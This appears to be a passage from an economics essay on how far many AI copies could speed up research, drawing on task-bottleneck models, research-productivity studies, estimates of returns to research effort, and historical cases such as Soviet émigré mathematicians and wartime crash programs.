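A shortage of chips is one example of a wider problem, in which a few slow tasks hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the growth models, treats research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The effect of AI depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the weakest tasks limit the overall result.

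Jones's main examples combine the tasks by a harmonic mean, as Amdahl's law does, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median field was close to a harmonic mean. However, they studied differences among the people on a team, not what machines could do.

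In Jones's model, if a third of research spending goes to machines and they become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 times, but in Jones's model the laboratory also moves the money it saves to the slow tasks. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and buildings did the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The gain is much larger if machines take over people's tasks. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they did 90% of those tasks, it would be 225 times as fast.

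Jones argues that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. The model allows for much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking.

Tadepalli finds a similar ceiling for AI research. If the people in a laboratory concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI labor is unlimited everywhere else, research output can rise to at most

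(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If people have to do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times. If they have to do a tenth, it is about 370 times. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true ceiling could be lower.

The ceiling on output rises only if the AI takes over more kinds of work. If it is capped at human level, it can't do some of them, and people may keep doing others themselves because they don't trust AI with them.

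### Human review

People will probably still do at least some of the checking, because a laboratory doing alignment research cannot assume its copies are honest. Review already slows work even where sabotage is not the main worry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of the week reviewing code would need four-fifths of it to review eight times as much. Employees also came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue.

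Suppose a laboratory has 20 people who can each check five results a week, for a total of 100. If 1,000 copies of an automated researcher each produce two results a week, 1,900 of the 2,000 go unchecked. Adding another 1,000 copies would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of results checked.

The laboratory can try to get more out of those 100 checks. Copies could rerun each other's experiments and pass on only the most important results, provided that people trust them to choose. People could check results less thoroughly, but more errors would get through. AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that led to past incidents on its website. Benjamin Jones suggests that AI will take on a larger share of research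 if it becomes able to check its own work.

Review also takes calendar time. In Wen and colleagues' setup, ten successive training runs could take twenty hours. If a person has to approve each run before the next one starts, and each approval takes a working day, the same ten runs take two weeks. Hiring more reviewers would clear a queue, but each reviewer would still need a day to understand a result.

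### What faster thinking shortens

A hypothetical project would take one researcher 100 days. Thinking in which each step depends on the previous one takes 40 days, work that colleagues could share takes 20, training runs that must follow one another take 30, and human review takes 10.

| Researchers | Days to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at human pace | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 at human pace | 80 | 1.25 |
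| 1 at 15 times human pace | 44 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 at 15 times human pace | 43 | 2.3 |
| Any number, thinking infinitely fast | 40 | 2.5 |

One fast researcher would finish this project sooner than a thousand slow ones, because so much of the work is sequential thinking. Speeds beyond 15 times human pace save little more time, since training and review still take 40 days. Faster researchers can shorten training and review only indirectly, by designing smaller experiments, abandoning hopeless runs early or writing reports that are easier to check. Halving both would bring the project down to about 23 days.

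With enough chips, a thousand copies could also run many such projects at once. But each project takes ten days of a reviewer's time, so a laboratory with ten reviewers can finish at most one project a day, however many copies it runs.

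## Long-run data on research effort and results

Most of the available evidence on how soon a laboratory would run into these limits is historical. Economists have compared the research effort put into a field with how fast the field advanced, in some cases over most of a century.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of research effort and results. It covers the US economy as a whole, as well as computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. In almost every case, research effort had risen a great deal while research productivity had fallen sharply.

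### Counting researchers by what they cost

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending rather than headcount. They divide a field's spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the *effective number of researchers*, which is the number of graduates the money could have hired. A company that spends $10 million in a year when such a graduate earns $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

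In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide research spending by wages instead of ordinary prices because wages rise as technology improves, so a company has to spend more every year to keep the same staff. Adjusting only for inflation would count that extra spending as extra research. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided they earn less.

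The count of effective researchers includes their laboratories and instruments, so doubling it means doubling those too. A company that doubles its AI copies without buying more chips for experiments should probably expect a smaller gain than if it doubled both.

### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at about the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

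Research effort on chips rose 8-fold by a stricter count of the relevant spending and 26-fold by a looser one. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Help from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science, would make chip researchers look more productive, so it could explain the decline in their productivity only if there used to be more of it.

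Yield per acre, the measure of progress for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn, yet yields grew no faster. These results depend heavily on what counts as research. When Bloom and colleagues also included work on crop protection, such as pesticides, corn research rose only about 5-fold, and research productivity in cotton increased.

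Drug companies' research effort rose about 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while their research productivity, measured by the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per unit of effort, fell 5-fold. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of published papers or clinical trials. Each published breast cancer trial corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006. Papers are a doubtful measure of effort, since the same researchers may be publishing more.

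Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before the decline began. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. Alignment is a young field and could still be in that early stage, in which case its β would be below zero for now.

Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on US stock markets to check whether their cases were unusual. Across 469 companies with three decades of data, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured as sales growth per unit of research effort, fell 9.2-fold. Part of that fall came from rising effort, and the rest came from sales growth dropping by more than half, which can happen for many reasons besides a shortage of ideas.

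For the whole economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while this growth has slowed by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, the United States would have to double its research effort just as often.

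| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
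| Wheat, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) | −0.9 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Companies, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 |

These are the working paper's figures. The published β for the whole economy is 3.1, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite.

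Chips have the lowest positive β in the table. Each doubling of transistor numbers lowers research productivity by only about 13%, whereas a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would lower it by about 90%. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because the industry achieved more than twenty doublings.

### A thousandfold increase at the usual pace

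Every β in the table assumes that λ is 1. For Moore's law, research effort grew 6.8% a year and transistor numbers grew 35%, so λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1, or λ = 0.3 with β = 0.06, fits as well as λ = 1 with β = 0.2.

A thousandfold increase in the chip industry's workforce for one year in 1971 would have produced as much progress as 62 years of the industry's actual growth if λ is 1, 21 years if λ is 0.5, and 7 years if λ is 0.3. The industry's history is consistent with all three estimates.

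The chip industry's workforce grew by 6.8% a year, which is fast by historical standards, but at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about a century. That leaves time to train people, open new lines of work and build better tools. Bloom and colleagues recognized in 2017 that λ might differ between the short run and the long run. They thought that doubling research within a year could cause a lot of duplication and use up the available talent, while a gradual increase would cause less of both problems. A laboratory that starts thousands of copies of a model in a week is an extreme case of a short-run increase.

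Bloom and colleagues left λ at 1 because they were asking whether research productivity had fallen, and a lower λ changes the size of the fall but seldom its direction. When they tried λ = ¾, the decline for the whole economy shrank from 5.3% a year to 4.1%. Their study is therefore good evidence that steady progress has required ever more research, but it was not designed to measure what a sudden increase in researchers would achieve.

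### Percentages or bushels

In *Should-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong accepted that ideas are getting harder to find if progress is measured as percentage growth, but asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

According to an essay published by the OECD, American agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields went from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%. Research productivity therefore fell when measured by percentage growth in yields, but stayed roughly constant when measured by bushels added per acre.

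In the standard formula, a fixed group of researchers adds the same absolute amount every year when β is exactly 1. DeLong's question is therefore whether β should have to exceed 0 or 1 before anyone concludes that ideas are getting harder to find. The choice of threshold reverses the conclusion for chips, because each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971. It doesn't change the conclusion for the whole economy or most of the crops, where β is far above 1.

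Bloom and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They measured ideas in percentages because growth models do, and because steady economic growth means growth at a steady percentage rate. For life expectancy, which has risen by a fairly steady number of years each decade, they counted years instead.

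In the corn example, the estimate of β also depends on which research is counted. With constant research, those yields imply a β of 1, but Bloom and colleagues found 4.5 or 7.2 because they counted research aimed specifically at corn, which had grown quickly. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) also disputes how Bloom and colleagues defined ideas, drawing mainly on American agriculture. The scale used to measure ideas matters less for a laboratory than in this debate, because changing it alters β but not λ.

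### Whether ideas or growth became scarcer

Another objection is that companies might find as many good ideas as ever but grow more slowly for other reasons. A study that divides growth by research spending would then show a decline in research productivity that hadn't happened.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used 45 years of data on patenting by US companies to examine separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per unit of research have increased. Companies whose patenting grows faster also tend to have faster growth in labor productivity, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady. However, companies' growth after accounting for their patents has declined.

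*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, discusses what lower gains per researcher would mean for AI. If they were the main obstacle to growth, adding many AI researchers would be the obvious remedy, but more researchers may not remove a different obstacle.

The weak point is the use of patents to measure ideas. A company can patent smaller advances than it used to, or file more patents because the law has changed. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly answers this objection, since it reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting either. The objection most weakens Bloom and colleagues' figures for companies and for the whole economy. It hardly applies to their results on Moore's law and crop yields, where they measured technical performance directly and still found that research productivity had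 fallen.

Alignment research could have the same gap, with copies producing more results but bringing a laboratory no closer to a system it can trust.

### Less able recruits

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), Ekerdt and Wu argue that a substantial part of the historical decline in research productivity occurred because the research profession expanded and hired people it would once have turned down. They modeled how workers choose between research and other jobs, used earnings data to estimate ability, and found that the average ability of researchers had fallen substantially.

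Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, each newcomer is half as able as the original members, and the field keeps advancing at the same rate. Progress per person has fallen 10-fold. But the 1,000 researchers are equivalent to only 550 of the original ones, so progress per unit of ability has fallen 5.5-fold. At λ = 1, an economist who ignored ability would overestimate β by about a third.

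Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which should already correct for the fall in researchers' average ability if less able researchers earn correspondingly less. Ekerdt and Wu doubt that this corrects for enough of the fall, because the last researcher hired may be much less productive than the average one. They also regard the fall as temporary, since it ends once the share of workers in research stops growing.

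Falling ability among researchers can also distort estimates of λ. If a country doubles its research staff by hiring weaker scientists, output less than doubles even if nobody duplicates work, and the shortfall looks like crowding. Copies of one model are all equally able, so this effect makes estimates of λ from human workforces too low for them.

### Trying to measure λ

Separating λ from β requires periods when research effort changed out of step with knowledge. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, looked for such variation in Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy and found very little. From 1948 to 2014, research effort and productivity rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974.

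A rule of thumb shows how much information this destroys. The number of useful observations shrinks by a factor of one minus the square of the correlation:

67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

The 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating the two exponents, λ and β, as three years would. Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 3. Once they ruled out negative values of λ, they could estimate the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

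Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of 0, at which the number of researchers would have no effect on progress. In that case, steady growth would not need to be explained by ideas getting harder to find, and β could be 0 too. They argue that anyone who thinks growing numbers of researchers drove American productivity has to believe it for reasons outside these data, though they don't claim that research is useless.

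One reason for the poor fit may be that the data measure the wrong research. Many inventions depend on work in several fields, and Bloom and colleagues dropped some promising cases for this reason. For example, they could not find a way to add up the research that helped lower the price of light, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on volunteers' computers. The study measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and progress by the computing power Stockfish needed to reach a given playing strength. These two series moved together much less closely than those in the national data, and the data included about 250 observations between 2013 and 2024.

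The estimates from the full data were 0.39 for λ, with a standard error of 0.08, and 0.48 for β, with λ/β at 0.82. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing would have put λ/β at 2.4, about three times as high. This is a reason for caution about the shortcut, which people often use for AI research because better data are scarce.

Stockfish is a useful comparison for automated research because its progress depends on many computerized experiments. But the estimate describes extra tests, not extra developers. Developers may also run more tests when they have a promising idea, which would make testing look more effective than it is. Testing grew by about 23% a year, or roughly tenfold over the period, which is far less than a thousandfold increase.

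Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for four fields with only one observation each: computer vision, reinforcement learning, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For computer vision, the estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 6. The other ranges were about as wide or wider. The researchers' 90% range before using the data was about 0.08 to 12.7, so the data narrowed it considerably, but not enough to show whether λ is above or below 1.

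### Older estimates from patents

Other studies compare countries, companies or years to estimate how new knowledge, usually counted in patents, varies with research effort. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of these studies by Sequeira and Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns, with an average λ of only about 0.2. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates varied a good deal, and tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by labor and lower when they covered only rich countries.

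The appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists individual estimates going back to the 1980s. The last column of the table below shows what each λ would imply for a field with a thousand times the research effort, if the exponent stayed the same at that scale.

| Evidence | λ | Pace with 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Sequeira and Neves | 0.2 | 4 times |
| Patents in the United States | 0.12 to 0.34 | 2 to 10 times |
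| United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 2 to 28 times |
| Patents in OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 to 355 times |
| Stockfish (95% range) | 0.23 to 0.55 | 5 to 45 times |

The patent studies may put λ too low. Random errors in measuring research effort pull estimates toward zero. Economists can correct for this with instrumental variables, which isolate changes in effort that have an outside cause. Sequeira and Neves found that studies using them got higher estimates of λ. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can also hide the effect of research.

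The patent studies also tend to find less growth in difficulty than Bloom and colleagues did. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) combined estimates of how existing knowledge affects new research. Erdil and colleagues describe the result as only weakly diminishing returns, which suggests a β well below 3. The two literatures count knowledge in different units, so their β values are not directly comparable. Still, they differ as one would expect when the exponents are hard to separate. Bloom and colleagues assume no crowding and attribute the whole decline to harder ideas, while the patent studies find a great deal of crowding and so attribute less of the decline to difficulty.

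### Where 0.3 to 0.7 comes from

Forecasts of AI progress often use a λ between about 0.3 and 0.7. This range is a compromise between low estimates and higher conventional assumptions, and no study has measured it.

Some data support the lower end. The Stockfish estimate is 0.39, and several of the patent studies find 0.3 or more. Forethought interviewed five AI researchers, whose guesses imply values from 0.10 to 0.44, though those guesses also allowed for a shortage of chips, which is separate from crowding.

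The upper end is based more on convention. It is close to the ¾ that Bloom and colleagues used in 2017 to check their conclusions, which they did not estimate. They wrote that economists had no consensus on the right value, and that it might be above 1 if researchers benefit from having more colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use ¾. They derive β from that choice, so the fact that the two values together fit the historical data is not evidence for ¾.

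A forecaster could defend a λ above the patent estimates, because copies don't become less able as their number grows and because errors in the data probably bias estimates of λ downward. But a sudden increase in workforce should cause more duplication than a gradual one, and a laboratory may not be able to expand its chips along with its copies. Nobody knows the net effect of these corrections, which matters because the speedup from a thousandfold increase in workforce is about 16 times as large at λ = 0.7 as at λ = 0.3. Better evidence would have to come from cases where research effort jumped before the stock of knowledge could grow in response.

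## What happened when researchers or funding increased suddenly

Governments have caused a few sudden increases in researchers or funding, usually without meaning to. The Soviet Union's collapse sent mathematicians abroad, and Nazi Germany drove out its Jewish scientists. These events are useful to economists because the change in research labor had little to do with the state of the science. A field normally gains researchers when it looks promising, so it is hard to tell how much of its later progress they caused. After a political shock, economists can compare the fields it affected most with those it barely affected.

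### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, mathematicians needed official permission to publish abroad, and the authorities read their foreign mail, so Soviet and American mathematicians came to concentrate on different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, just over 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers, compared with about 7 for the average established American mathematician.

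In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians by how closely their work before 1990 matched the Soviet mix of fields. They estimated that someone whose fields matched perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than someone whose fields were unrelated, a loss equal to about a third of the average American mathematician's output.

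Soviet mathematicians brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor had helped him with a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years, and the share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled. But there were hardly any new jobs. From 1990–91 to 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments it fell. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12% in 1991. Many of the established mathematicians who lost out moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing.

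To see whether American mathematics gained overall, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the established Americans would have published without the influx.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by established Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by Soviet émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

The total was 236 papers a year below the prediction in the first eight years and 284 above it over the whole period. Neither difference is statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence against adding researchers. The 95% range for the whole period runs from about −40 to 610 papers a year. If the émigrés had displaced nobody, the difference would have been 433, so the data fit both complete displacement and none. The first eight years give stronger evidence of displacement, because the range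 stops at about 135, well below the 371 papers that the émigrés wrote.

The totals also leave out everyone who first published after 1989, so they can't show whether the émigrés drew new people into mathematics. Borjas and Doran looked at students separately and found that those with an émigré adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but the far more numerous students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse.

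Other countries received émigrés too. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, established researchers in Soviet-style fields lost more where the influx was larger. That pattern is much weaker across all 26 countries in the study. In Israel, where émigrés increased the number of mathematicians by 12%, the estimated loss was smaller than in the United States and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

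Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to a shortage of academic jobs and journal pages, and suggest that the attention of leading researchers may also be scarce. Copies of an AI model don't need academic jobs, but they would still compete for the attention of the people who decide which results to build on.

### German Jewish chemists after 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. Of the 535 chemists on German and Austrian university faculties, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

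Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied how the arrival of German Jewish émigré chemists affected American patenting. They compared 60 patent classes in which the émigrés patented with 106 in which only other German chemists did. They counted only patents by American inventors and excluded the émigrés' own. After 1933, patenting in the émigrés' classes rose by about 75 patents per class per year relative to the comparison classes, or 31% of the comparison classes' average.

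The émigrés might have picked classes that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been choosing fields for their American prospects. The estimated increase rose to 71%. One explanation is that antisemitism kept the émigrés out of the most promising American fields, so the simpler comparison understated their effect.

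Established American inventors gained nothing, and became slightly less likely to patent. The increase came from newcomers to the émigrés' patent classes, about three-quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Incumbents therefore failed to benefit in both chemistry and mathematics, but chemistry had room for new people. A chemical company could hire another chemist without waiting for a professor to retire, and the patent office does not limit the number of patents it grants. The émigrés also brought knowledge that American chemistry was short of. Before 1933, American inventors had patented about a third less in the émigrés' classes than in the comparison classes.

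Even so, the estimate of 75 extra patents a year in each class is suspiciously large. Across 60 classes, it comes to about 4,500 a year, though some patents count in more than one class. Only 13 of the émigrés patented in the United States, and they took out 157 patents in half a century. Their influence did spread through collaborators. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré took out 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, and the 154 people who shared a patent with one of those collaborators took out 1,529. But the two groups together took out only about 55 patents a year.

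Younger refugee chemists, who are not in the main data, may explain some of the rest, as may the émigrés' students and readers. Some of it would probably have happened anyway. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue on its own pre-1933 trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

The gains were also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, some twenty years after the first dismissals. One would expect this delay if the émigrés mattered mainly for what they knew and whom they taught. In the standard formula, their arrival changed the stock of knowledge (A) more than the number of researchers (S), so the 31% rise in patenting is weak evidence about λ.

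### Departments and fields that lost a leading scientist

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studies how the same dismissals affected science departments in Germany. It compares departments that lost many researchers with those that lost few, and does the same for damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its human capital lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

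The lasting damage came mainly from weaker hiring afterwards. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that losing good colleagues from their own department did not make the remaining professors less productive, although losing good co-authors did, and PhD students suffered when the faculty got worse. The remaining professors did not become more productive either, as they might have if their departed colleagues had been crowding them out. There is therefore little sign, at the scale of a university department, of the crowding that a low λ implies.

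This result is limited. A department is a small part of a field, and researchers who duplicate one another's work are often in different cities. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working abroad, so science did not lose their work even though their German departments did. The Nazi government was also damaging its universities in other ways at the same time.

Equipment can still matter, despite the quick recovery from bombing. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studied fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost equipment and materials they had built up for a particular line of research produced less for a long time.

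Deaths are a cleaner test than dismissals because they remove one person and leave the institutions intact. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small subfields in which 452 leading life scientists had worked before dying mid-career with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, the total rose by around 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

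The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators were a tight group or could limit access to funding or journals.

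The standard formula can't represent this, since removing a researcher can only lower S. Some caution is needed because the newcomers came from other subfields, which may have published less as a result, and life scientists cluster in small communities where one person can matter a great deal. But a field with enough researchers can evidently still lack different approaches, and adding researchers who all follow the leading approach would not fix that.

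### Doubling a budget

Most governments that want more research add money and leave universities and companies to find the people. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. The budget grew roughly 15% a year, much faster than universities can train scientists.

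Universities responded to the doubling of the budget by building laboratories and hiring researchers, who then needed grants of their own. Applications kept increasing after the budget stopped growing. The share of research grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% around the time of the doubling to about 20% by 2006. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009) used the episode to warn against sudden increases that governments don't sustain, which are especially hard on young researchers.

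Nobody can say with much confidence how much the doubling sped up medical progress. Almost all of American biomedicine got more money at once, so there is no good comparison group, and a discovery can take decades to become a treatment.

Part of any sudden increase in research funding goes to higher salaries for the same scientists. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared the pay of American scientists and engineers over several decades with changes in federal research spending. Pay rose when spending rose, most of all in specialties tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore this rise in pay. The effect should fade as higher pay attracts more people into science. Its exact size is uncertain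 because national research spending moves together with many other things that affect pay.

Rising pay can also make returns to research labor look worse than they are. Suppose a government spends 20% more on a field and salaries there rise 8%. The field can then afford only 11% more researchers. If its output also rises 11%, λ is 1, but comparing output with spending would give an estimate of about 0.58. Bloom and colleagues' method of dividing spending by the average income of college graduates corrects for this only if scientists' pay rises no faster than other graduates' pay.

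A funder can also try to move existing scientists onto a new topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) used NIH competitions for grants on specified subjects to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Myers compared how willing scientists were to apply when their earlier research was close to the subject and when it was further away. Even a small change in direction took a lot of money. However, the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost. The estimates concern modest shifts within biomedicine, so moving a biologist into AI alignment would presumably cost more.

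A laboratory that runs AI copies avoids most of this because it doesn't have to outbid anyone for their time and can assign them to a new subject immediately. But if every laboratory wants more copies at once, the price of chips may rise as scientists' pay did, and then a doubled budget would again buy less than twice the research.

### Crash programs in the 1940s

The strongest evidence for large gains comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and a fuze that set off a shell as it neared its target. It also oversaw the early work on the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later.

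*America, Jump-Started*, by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), compares technologies and parts of the country that received more OSRD money with those that received less. Patenting rose more in the places and technologies with more funding, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. The effect of the wartime contracts is hard to separate from that of Cold War military spending, which went to many of the same places. The study measures where invention happened after the war and in which technologies, but not how much sooner radar or penicillin arrived because so many people worked on them.

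One reason to think the effort did save time is that the goals were clear. Engineers could test whether a radar set detected aircraft, and the armed forces could say which problem they wanted solved next. This made it worthwhile to try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, pursued several methods of enriching uranium and also built reactors to make plutonium, because its leaders could not tell in advance which would work. They knew that some of the effort would be wasted, but that they would be able to tell when a method succeeded.

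The programs also began with most of the science they needed. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and a team at Oxford had cured infected mice with it in 1940. British physicists had invented the cavity magnetron, which made compact radar possible, before the main American radar laboratory opened. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Bush attributed the war's medical advances to a large backlog of earlier basic research. Refugees brought some of the knowledge needed for the bomb. Moser and colleagues name Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe as the core of the Manhattan Project.

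Penicillin shows how much this mattered, because the Allies tried to make it in two ways. One program grew the mold in large tanks. The program needed better strains, better nutrients and a way to get air into the tanks, and researchers could test improvements to each separately. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, the program was producing enough penicillin for the Allied forces.

The other program tried to build penicillin from simple chemicals. Roughly a thousand British and American chemists worked on it, but they didn't agree on the molecule's structure until Dorothy Hodgkin's X-ray studies settled it in 1945. Even then, the available reactions tended to destroy the fragile ring at the molecule's center, and the program ended without a usable process. John Sheehan synthesized a form of penicillin in 1957, using a gentler reaction developed in the meantime.

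Both programs were equally urgent and had a clear goal and plenty of staff, but only the first succeeded in time. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, and two cases are too few to establish that war speeds up engineering but not theory. Still, the thousand chemists were waiting for results that a larger team could not easily have produced.

### How far the increases fall short of a thousandfold

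The migration studies have the best comparison groups, but they involve very small changes in the workforce. The wartime increases were far larger, but have poor comparison groups or none. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the main American radar laboratory, opened in late 1940 with a few dozen people and had nearly 4,000 by 1945.

The table shows how much faster research should go after increases of these sizes, according to the standard formula with λ = ¾ and the logarithmic version Trammell suggested. It treats money as if it bought research labor at a constant price.

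| Case | Increase | Pace, standard formula | Pace, logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians, United States | 1.5% | 1.011 times | 1.011 times |
| Soviet mathematicians, Israel | 12% | 1.089 times | 1.085 times |
| NIH budget, 1998–2003 | 2-fold | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| US federal research spending, 1940–1945 | at least 10-fold | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Radiation Laboratory staff, 1940–1945 | about 100-fold | 32 times | 4.5 times |

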